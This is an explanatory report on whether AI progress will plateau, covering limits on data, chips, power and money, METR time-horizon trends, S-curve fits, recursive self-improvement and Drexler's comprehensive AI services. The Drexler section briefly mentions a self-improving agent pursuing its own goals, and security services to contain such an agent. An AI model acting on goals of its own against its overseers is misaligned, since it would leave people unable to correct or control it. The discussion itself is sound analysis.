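The expert panel that assesses the field every five years for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is more pessimistic about scaling. In its November 2026 report, the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but concludes that the approach is running into limits on data and compute (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). It expects developers to rely more on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning, and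 does not predict a plateau (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*).

### Training data

Human text is probably the input closest to its limit. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in the field, estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Leading models already train on tens of trillions, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A developer that uses 30 trillion could increase its supply only tenfold, and would reach that limit in less than two and a half years if its use grew 2.6-fold a year. Stanford HAI cites an Epoch AI projection that developers will exhaust the stock between 2026 and 2032. Some leading researchers say developers have already used up the good text.

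Developers can add synthetic (AI-generated) data, but Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that it can fully replace human text in pre-training. Replacing real text with synthetic text can make a model's performance collapse, though keeping some real text prevents this. So far, synthetic data has mostly saved compute. Mixing it with real text can make training five to ten times faster, but the finished model performs no better than one trained on real text alone.

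Choosing training text more carefully has worked better. The open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (adjustable connection strengths) than xAI's Grok 4. It does about as well on several tests because its developers removed duplicates and poor material from the training data. Such filtering makes better use of existing text but doesn't add to it, and developers can remove the same poor material only once.

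Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards avoids the shortage of text in subjects like mathematics, where a program can produce new problems without human text. However, Hobbs and colleagues report that gains from this training seem to carry over to other tasks less well than gains from pre-training. If text ran out and automatic checks became the main source of improvement, models would keep getting better at mathematics and programming, while their abilities in subjects such as teaching fell further behind. A shortage of text is therefore more likely to make AI's abilities uneven than to stop its progress.

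### Chips, memory and power

The supply of chips has grown quickly so far. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has increased 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and now equals that of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. AI data centres can draw 29.6 gigawatts of power, about as much as New York state at peak demand.

Electricity supply is harder to expand at this speed. The International Energy Agency's November 2026 outlook projects that, under governments' stated policies, data centres worldwide will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the agency finds that delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are limiting growth. Planned projects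 in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and companies will not build all of them.

The power needed for the largest training runs has been growing much faster than the supply to data centres. Hobbs and colleagues put the increase at 2.3-fold a year from 2011 to 2025. Another five years at that rate would multiply the power needed by 64, while the supply to all data centres would only double. A single run uses a small part of the total supply, so the largest runs could keep growing for some time by taking a bigger share. Eventually they would compete with the AI company's paying customers for electricity.

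Hobbs and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-4, and that power would begin to limit further growth at about that time. Under the 2020 scaling law, that much more compute would cut error by 37%. Nobody has attempted a run of that size, and the estimate predates the memory shortage. AI orders and supply agreements now take up about half of the world's memory capacity, according to the market researcher IDC, whose forecast Android Authority describes in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026).

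Most shortages of this kind ease as manufacturers respond to high prices by building more factories. The supply of advanced chips is more vulnerable because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A war or a major earthquake in Taiwan could halt most production of new chips for years. TSMC's expansion in the United States, which began operating in 2025, reduces this risk only a little. During such a halt, developers could still train models on the chips already in data centres, but they could not keep making the models larger.

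Local opposition is a newer obstacle. In November 2026 American voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Constantin reports. The measures would restrict construction in various ways, and a company that loses a vote in one town can apply to another or build abroad. Grid delays make these votes matter more, because a developer needs a site with both spare electricity and willing neighbours, and each defeat leaves fewer such sites. Still, 41 local measures in a country with 5,427 data centres are more likely to make construction slower and more expensive than to end it.

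### Money

The compute cost of a leading training run rose 2.8-fold a year between 2015 and 2024, according to Hobbs and colleagues. At that rate, a developer that spends $1 billion on a run would spend about $61 billion on one four years later. Customers or investors have to supply that money, and they will do so only if they expect a return.

The AI100 panel concludes that "AI is not yet paying its way". According to Constantin, the panel found that investment in data centres and chips has surpassed earlier booms, but that AI's economic effect does not show up in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. Nvidia accounted for more than 15% of the US stock market's gains in 2025. A fall in confidence could therefore hurt investors well beyond the AI companies and make them less willing to finance the next round of AI investment.

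Revenue at the leading developers is still growing very fast. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026.

Anthropic's figures for the third quarter of 2026 support both views. Fortune, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), reports revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Growth over the previous quarter slowed from about 144% to about 47%, but even the slower rate would multiply revenue 4.7-fold in a year if it continued. The company had an operating loss of $567 million, or about three cents per dollar of revenue, so customers were paying for nearly all of its running costs. It blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term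 contracts for compute. Its net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes and had little to do with how the business performed.

Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, equivalent to 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company can easily afford this if revenue keeps growing several-fold a year. The risk is that growth stops, which would leave it unable to meet these commitments and put the suppliers that borrowed to build data centres for it in financial trouble too.

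The panel's finding and Anthropic's revenue are compatible, because that revenue is a cost to Anthropic's customers. Businesses may pay for AI for a year or two because they are experimenting or afraid of falling behind, but they will cut their budgets if they see no benefit. Benefits can also take time, since a company may have to reorganise its work before a new tool saves it money. The crucial uncertainty is whether customers will see returns before investors lose patience. Investors still seemed patient in mid-November. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic was then about to sell shares to the public and was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

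### Algorithms and falling costs

Developers can also get more from the compute they already have. Hobbs and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. Progress could slow if researchers have already found the easiest improvements. Progress may also depend on growth in compute, because the benefits of some ideas appear only in large models, and researchers need spare chips to test them.

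The price of using AI has fallen even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. This 750-fold fall was much steeper than the average trend.

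This figure measures the cost of an ability that models already have, not the cost of developing a better model, which has been rising. If the best models stopped improving, developers could keep making cheaper copies of them for years, and the trend might look just as strong. The figure also doesn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of cheaper chips or lower profit margins. Because it is based on test scores, it can overstate progress in practical work if developers train small models on material that resembles the tests.

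Lower costs help with the shortages, though. A company can use the savings to let a model reason for longer or to run many agents on one problem, and a job that is too expensive to automate this year may be cheap to automate next year. But cheaper reasoning won't fix a weakness such as poor taste if longer reasoning doesn't help with it.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Human researchers are also scarce, but AI may relieve that shortage. In 1965, the mathematician Irving John Good suggested that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Each machine could then design a better successor, a process Good called an "intelligence explosion" and researchers now usually call recursive self-improvement. Progress could avoid a plateau even without such an explosion, if AI did enough extra research to make up for slower growth in data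 and compute.

AI already does part of the programming and research at AI companies. Anthropic said in May that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems, Salvaggio reports, and OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Neither figure measures how much AI speeds up research. If programming took half of a team's time and AI made it instantaneous, the team would work only twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before.

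The best evidence on the overall effect comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's test results, compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

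The estimate is very uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that outsiders cannot check most of the evidence the team found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the ground that it could help competitors.

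Employee surveys are also a weak guide to how much AI tools speed up work. Hobbs and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20%, although the developers believed they had worked faster. Two other trials found gains of 26% and 30%. Those tools are now out of date, but people may misjudge newer ones in the same way.

Part of the recent acceleration may also be temporary. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, argues that models improved faster after 2024 because developers rapidly expanded reinforcement learning. If this training takes 1% of a developer's compute, the developer can make it 50 times larger without buying more chips. Once the training takes half, it can grow only about as fast as the developer's total compute. The post predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's finding does not rule this out, because the team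 thinks factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025.

#### Whether the process would run away

AI assistance could keep progress going without causing an explosion. Whether it does depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. In a simple model, a 10% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to add r times 10%, which then adds r² times 10%, and so on. If r is less than 1, the additions shrink and the total improvement comes to 10% ÷ (1 − r). If r is 1, the additions stay the same size and the process sustains itself, and if r is greater than 1, they grow.

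In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the simple model, this means r is between 0.1 and 0.2, so a 10% improvement would eventually grow to between 11% and 12.5%. Naam argues that new ideas become harder to find as a field advances and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. Developers may therefore need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He still expects progress to be extremely fast compared with other technologies, and points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

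Naam argued in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's estimate, published in November, is evidence that progress has sped up, at least at one company. But a company can double its pace once without being able to double it again, so the estimate does not refute his calculation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers it possible, by a naive extrapolation from the METR report, that full recursive self-improvement is less than a year away. That extrapolation extends a short and uncertain trend, much of which rests on tasks with clear answers.

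Two METR researchers, who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) with seven other economists, consider why an acceleration might not last. Developers could run short of data, compute for training or for running the AI researchers, or the means to do experiments. AI might also become good at research without becoming better at anything else. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The least certain part of their model is how much a more capable AI would speed up the discovery of better algorithms, and Naam's argument depends most on that part.

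Time is another constraint. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a 2026 paper published by the research organisation Forethought, examines the generation time, meaning how long it takes for one AI system to produce an improved successor. Suppose every generation doubles AI's ability. If each takes six months, ability grows exponentially, by about a thousandfold in five years. If the first takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the model predicts infinitely many generations within one year. The paper shows that this second kind of growth requires the generation time to approach zero rapidly. Leading training runs have lasted more than 100 days, and new chips and power plants take years, so developers would have to find improvements that need none of these.

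Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that large research projects waste more effort as developers add compute and agents, because more of the agents repeat one another's work, and that progress will probably be closer to linear than explosive. More agents also need more chips, so using them to make up for a shortage of researchers can create a shortage of compute. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days.

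### Which shortages would stop progress

If compute quadruples each year and algorithms become 2.8 times more efficient, the combined effect is equivalent to increasing compute about 11-fold a year, so a tenfold gain takes less than a year. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, a tenfold gain would take a little over two years. By this rough calculation, progress would slow by more than half but would not stop. It would slow further if better algorithms depend on ever larger experiments, but less if AI systems find them faster than people did.

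Shortages of electricity, memory and building sites would probably have less effect than this, because they would slow the growth of compute without ending it. The loss of Taiwan's chip production could stop that growth for several years. A lack of human text would slow improvement mainly in fields where nobody can check answers automatically, which are the fields where AI is already weakest. The text shortage could keep AI narrow in practice even while the best models continued to set records.

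A shortage of money could halt progress most suddenly, because money pays for the data, computing power and research. If investors concluded that customers would never see a return from AI, developers might cancel their largest training runs within months. The halt would be temporary, though, because the chips and published research would remain, costs would continue to fall, and a successful product could bring investors back.

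A plateau would last only if researchers also ran out of ideas for making better use of the compute they have. Naam argues that ideas are getting harder to find, which makes this conceivable, but he expects rapid progress to continue. METR found no strong sign of such a limit for the coming year. If AI takes over more of the research, a long slowdown would most likely come from steps it cannot speed up, such as building power plants and waiting for experiments to finish.

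## What measured trends and forecasts say about a plateau

If a shortage were already holding AI back, the best models should be improving more slowly than before. The best-known measure of their progress, from METR, tracks how long a task AI agents can complete, and it shows no slowdown so far. But researchers at the University of Pennsylvania looked at the same figures in early 2026 and concluded that a plateau might be close.

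### How METR computes a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and an agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their successful times to get each task's length. An AI agent then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results:

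chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. A model with a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 would have an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 30% chance on a 48-hour one. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 70 minutes.

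GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it succeeded about half the time, on average, at tasks that take people about that long, but its chance of success differed greatly between tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had varying results across attempts on the rest. This unevenness, which the average does not show, makes agents hard to rely on.

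### The trend so far

In March 2025, METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and got the same figure for the whole period. But the doubling time was 131 days, or a little over four months, for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by 17.

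Some of that acceleration came from the change in tasks. The new set cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

METR published the newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), an update that added much longer tasks. GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, because few people have been timed on tasks this long.

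METR had the same problem before, on a smaller scale. The January test had 31 tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more, but people had been timed on only five of them. A March analysis by METR (2026) found that no task was longer than 30 hours and that the choice of tasks was the largest source of uncertainty. It put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, or 7 hours 11 minutes using only the private tasks. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model passes nearly every task, a few more or fewer failures can change its estimate substantially, and by May METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. If a slowdown had begun among the strongest models last spring, it would have been hard to detect until the longer tasks were available.

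METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans included. Individual horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. This makes sense because doubling every human time would double every horizon without changing the time between doublings. An error that grew with task length would be more serious. METR may have introduced one by giving its hardest tasks to its best people, and ErnestScribbler has asked for the data to check.

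Equal multiples of human time may also not be equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that they are. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so a model can go from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour in early 2025. Part of the speed-up between them may have come from how little difficulty rises over that range. But that can't explain the next year, when the horizon still doubled about every four months, from two hours for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

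### An S-curve in the same data

An S-curve, or sigmoid, starts like exponential growth, is steepest at its midpoint and then flattens towards a ceiling. METR had considered using an S-curve but rejected it because it saw no sign of growth slowing. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They put the midpoint at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out, and concluded that AI might plateau soon.

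An S-curve reaches half of its ceiling at its midpoint. In June 2025 the best models had horizons of a little over 100 minutes on METR's original tasks, which puts the ceiling at roughly three and a half hours. The table compares this ceiling with METR's measurements.

| Model | METR's result published | Time horizon | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.9 hours | 0.8 |
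| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 16 hours or more | at least 4.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about 40 hours | about 11 |

METR changed its tasks over time, so the later multiples are rough. Opus 4.5 was already above the ceiling seven weeks before the paper appeared, but Ge and colleagues did not include it, and its confidence interval was wide enough to leave doubt. Opus 4.6 removed most of that doubt eleven days after the paper appeared, because the bottom of its interval is well above three and a half hours.

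The S-curve had looked like a much better fit than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But Ge and colleagues calculated those errors on the horizons themselves, so the newest models, which have the longest horizons, dominate the result. A 10% miss on a horizon of 170 minutes adds 289 to the sum of squared errors, while a tenfold miss on GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds, adds almost nothing. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so equal percentage errors count equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. In effect, they fitted their curve to half a dozen models from a single year, and METR warns that with so little data, small changes can move the curve's ceiling enormously.

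The doubling times also count against a simple S-curve, wherever its ceiling is. On such a curve, the percentage growth rate falls from the start and reaches half its original value at the midpoint. The horizon should therefore have been taking longer and longer to double by mid-2025, but METR found it doubling faster.

### What happens if breakthroughs stop

The paper's second model is more interesting, because it explains how growth could look exponential for years and still end. It splits a model's horizon into two parts:

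horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability comes from pre-training and the simpler kinds of post-training. The reasoning term covers training a model to work through a problem step by step, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. It is zero for models without that training. Each part follows its own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Ge and colleagues multiply the two parts because reasoning adds little without a good base model.

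When quantities multiply, their percentage growth rates roughly add. If base ability levels off just as reasoning starts to improve quickly, their product keeps growing, and a series of such inventions can look like one smooth exponential. Ge and colleagues prove this for any number of evenly spaced S-curves. The product grows fastest in percentage terms before the first midpoint and slows somewhat as each curve flattens. After the last midpoint, it can increase at most fourfold.

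Fitted to METR's data, the model puts the midpoint for base ability at 21 November 2024 and the midpoint for reasoning at 6 June 2026. Its projection stays close to METR's seven-month trend until early July 2026 and then flattens. From its midpoint onwards, the reasoning term can at most double. The seven-month trend would have reached about six hours by that midpoint, so if base ability had nearly stopped growing, the ceiling would be around 12 hours. Mythos Preview passed 12 hours in May, before the projected slowdown.

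The general idea is harder to test than these numbers because its defenders can attribute any continued growth to a new breakthrough. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes progress will plateau without one, so it matters whether one has occurred since.

OpenAI's data suggest that its base models have begun to improve faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) discusses how well 13 of these models predict text from the company's own codebase. Their prediction error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. The slow years fit the claim that base ability had levelled off, but the faster fall since then means the levelling-off did not last, at least at OpenAI.

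But better prediction has not yet produced a matching jump in test results. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a METR research note of 5 December, two broader indices of ability show no such jump. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer output before they answer.

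*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous thread begun in 2024, interprets the recent acceleration in a way that would support Ge and colleagues. On one of those indices, OpenAI's rate of progress doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did not double until late 2025. METR tentatively attributed most of Anthropic's speed-up to AI helping with research, but nostalgebraist suspects it was the same gain from reasoning training that OpenAI had made a year earlier. If so, each company has sped up only once, and neither has shown that it can do so again. A second jump at OpenAI without any new training method would be good evidence against this explanation.

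Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were. They called continued exponential growth plausible and did not claim to have proved that a plateau was coming. Their own forecast also turned out to be fragile. The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so nobody can reliably locate the ceiling before growth has clearly slowed. For the same reason, METR's good exponential fit can't rule out a plateau next year.

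Whether AI progress appears to speed up or slow down also depends on the scale used to measure it. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, the way a degree Celsius always stands for the same change in temperature. Growth that is exponential in hours is a straight line in the logarithm of hours, and neither scale is more correct. This weakens any claim that AI is "slowing" or "accelerating" in an absolute sense. It matters less for a plateau, because a measure that has stopped rising is flat on any scale.

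### Whether the trend should last as long again

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used the failed S-curve as his main example in a May 2026 essay. He argued that people who expect a plateau need either a model of what drives AI progress or a reason to ignore the usual default, Lindy's law. This is the rule that something of unknown lifespan will probably last about as long again as it already has. If the trend began in 2019, it was seven years old, so the median expectation was seven more years. Alexander put the chance that it would end within two years at 22%.

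Suppose someone observes a trend at a random point in its duration. The fraction that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A seven-year-old trend will end within two years only if more than 7/9 of its duration has passed, which has a 2/9, or 22%, chance of being true. The chance that it will end within four years is 4/11, or 36%.

The risk Alexander's rule gives depends heavily on when the trend began, which the rule doesn't determine. He mentions 2017 as another possible start, which would make the trend nine years old and cut its chance of ending within two years to 18%. But his rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and METR's data suggest that it changed in 2024. That would make the trend two years old and the chance 50%.

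The 22% also depends on the choice of Pareto distribution, a type of curve in which a few things last much longer than the rest. A Pareto distribution with fewer long survivors would give 40% with the same starting date. Alexander admits he doesn't know what it means to assume such a distribution for AI.

More basically, the rule implies that the longer a trend has lasted, the less likely it is to end soon. That seems right for a geyser or a book that has stayed in print for a century. But AI's growth uses up its inputs faster every year, and the electricity needed for the largest training runs more than doubles annually. The risk of hitting a limit should therefore rise with time, though AI's help with research reduces it. Alexander offers the rule only to people who treat AI as a black box, and forecasters now have enough information about chips, power and money to do better.

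On the other hand, 22% is probably too high an estimate of the chance of a plateau, because a trend can end without one. Growth could speed up, or slow from one doubling every four months to one every year.

Alexander's historical examples are still a useful warning. Year after year, United Nations forecasters wrongly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters wrongly predicted that solar installations would. These cases show that people who know a trend must end somewhere are tempted to predict that it will end right after their latest data point. Alexander chose them because the forecasters failed, so they don't show how often such predictions come true.

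### Progress on work that is harder to check

METR's original tasks all had answers that a program could score. For the November update, its researchers also tried tasks that need judgement. They asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5's evaluation designs were "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year ago was clearly below it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend yet.

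Results from inside AI companies also show much shorter time horizons than METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that the horizon at 80% success, on work employees actually hand to agents, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart implied.

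The 80% standard may exaggerate this gap. Some of the tasks that employees assign could be impossible as stated, an objection that Naam addresses in an addendum. If more than a fifth were impossible, no model could reach 80% at any task length. METR also had not measured these models directly, so Naam converted their scores on a general index into METR-style horizons. But his conversion would have to be off by a factor of more than 30 to account for the whole gap. His figures are better evidence for AI that stays narrow in practice than for a plateau, because even the real-world horizon is growing.

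### Scenarios and expert opinion

Even forecasters who expected fast progress in 2026 underestimated it. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, and gave an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The older trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her guess in case the recent acceleration was real. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that by early March she considered the forecast much too conservative. Astra's time horizon of a working week is close to the top of her range.

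The OECD's scenarios for 2030, published in February, have become outdated even faster. In the one called "Progress Stalls", the best systems of 2030 resemble those of 2025. At the end of 2025 the longest time horizon was about five hours. It is now about eight times that, and AI has also settled several famous problems in mathematics. The scenario could come true as written only if developers lost abilities they already have or governments took the strongest models out of use.

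Progress could still stall, but at a higher level. If it stopped in 2027, agents would be able to do a week of well-specified programming, and they would get cheaper every year. The OECD's description may be more accurate for work that depends on taste and judgement, where the systems of 2030 could still need as much supervision as those of 2025.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, includes a "Plateau" among its scenarios for advanced AI, and the UK government's 2026 set includes one in which progress is slow. Planners write such scenarios to see whether a policy would work in very different futures. Including a plateau means they think it is worth preparing for, not necessarily that they think it is likely.

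Surveys record how likely researchers think different outcomes are, but they go out of date quickly. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About three quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before any of the 2026 results. They were also not predicting a plateau, because someone can doubt that scaling will be enough and still expect new methods to work. The median forecast of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task comes from an even older survey, from 2023.

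More recent forecasters disagree about speed, but few of those discussed here expect progress to stop soon. Neither the AI100 panel nor Naam predicts a plateau, although Naam thinks the most dramatic forecasts are wrong by a factor of 100 or more. Some forecasters who rely on METR's trend think that as early as 2027, AI will complete projects that take people years. All these forecasters follow AI closely enough to publish on it, and such people may be more inclined to expect large changes.

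*From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 paper on the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, argues that if progress halts, it is more likely to halt before human level than exactly at it. This is plausible because limits on data, chips or algorithms have no obvious connection to what a human brain can do, so it would be a coincidence if one fell at human level. The best counterargument is that models learn mostly from human writing, which might keep them near the level of the people who wrote it. That seemed more convincing before models trained with reinforcement learning outperformed most mathematicians on some problems.

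AI's abilities are so uneven that a halt in progress would probably leave it at different levels on different tasks. If progress stopped today, models would be far better than most people at proving theorems and worse than many at judging whether a lesson is dull. AI would then fall short of AGI under a definition that requires competence at most intellectual tasks, and employers would still have to decide which jobs to give it.

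## Whether general systems will be used only as specialised services

AI could keep improving and still stay narrow in use, because most businesses buy software for a specific job. An airline that wants its manuals translated needs accurate translations at a low price, and gains nothing from a translator that can also plan a merger. In 2019 K. Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his work on nanotechnology, developed this idea into a theory of how AI could become extremely capable without anyone needing to build a general agent.

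### Drexler's AI services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, described advanced AI as a growing collection of services. Researchers who worried about advanced AI at the time mostly imagined a single agent that would improve its own software until it far outperformed people, and would then pursue its own goals. Each of Drexler's services performs a bounded task, which means it delivers a definite result with limited resources and time. A translation service, for instance, may need wide knowledge of history, psychology and engineering to translate well, but Drexler argued that this knowledge would not lead it to do anything other than translate.

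The theory needs four premises. Useful work must divide into bounded tasks, and specialised systems must do each task at least as well as a general system would. Combining these systems must not create a general agent with goals of its own. The gains from building such an agent must not outweigh the extra difficulty and danger for anyone.

One of the services Drexler describes is developing new services. If no existing system can do what a customer needs, this service trains a new system or combines several existing ones. The collection could therefore take on any task, which is why Drexler calls it comprehensive and equates the word with the "general" in AGI. AI as a whole would be general even if each product were narrow. A company that could order any service within a day would have most of what an AGI could give it.

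Drexler saw risks in this. Services could help criminals, companies could use them to make addictive products, and somebody could use them to build a dangerous agent. He thought people would probably build AGI "unless actively prevented", because so many want to, and he hoped that capable security services would exist by then to contain it.

### Whether work divides into separate tasks

Engineers already build complicated systems from parts. A self-driving car has one component that recognises objects and another that plans a route. Drexler expected the same approach to work for jobs as complex as designing spacecraft.

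In *Comments on CAIS* (short for comprehensive AI services), the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) objected that many complex tasks are hard to divide among separate services. While writing his critique, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and reading and kept revising as he wrote. He could not see how one service could hold that understanding while another wrote the essay. Ngo accepted that an AI system might have separate parts inside, but he argued that if people have to specify the parts and understand how they connect, the system will lose to one whose parts developed freely in training.

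Companies divide nearly all their work among employees, which seems to support Drexler. But each employee brings a general understanding of the world to a specialised job, and can ask a colleague when something doesn't fit. OpenAI's use of 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem similarly shows that even a very hard problem can be divided, but such agents run on broadly capable models, so it doesn't show that 10,000 narrow systems could have done the same.

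### Whether specialised systems are as good

A specialised system can be small and cheap to run, and its developer can test it thoroughly on its one task. Drexler also argued that training a system hard for one task narrows it, because any work it does on something else is wasted.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, disagreed in a 2019 summary of Drexler's report. Engineers in image recognition and language processing had once combined separately designed components, such as one for grammar and one for meaning, but then found that a single network did better when they trained it end to end, from raw input to final answer. Shah expected services to come first because structured systems need less computing power, but he expected general agents to overtake them later at most tasks.

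Language technology has mostly developed as Shah expected. One general model can now translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write programs. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had expected specialised systems to provide these services, and that language models had weakened his argument that a general agent would be too complicated to build. He still thought his theory described the industry well, because companies were adapting general models to focused roles with extra training and instructions.

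Developers start from a general model because it costs less when spread over many jobs. Suppose that training one costs $1 billion and adapting it to each job costs $1 million, while building a specialised system from scratch costs $50 million. The general model is then cheaper for a developer that wants to cover more than about 20 jobs. The specialised system may still cost less per use, so a company that performs one simple task billions of times might prefer it, or might compress the general model into a smaller one.

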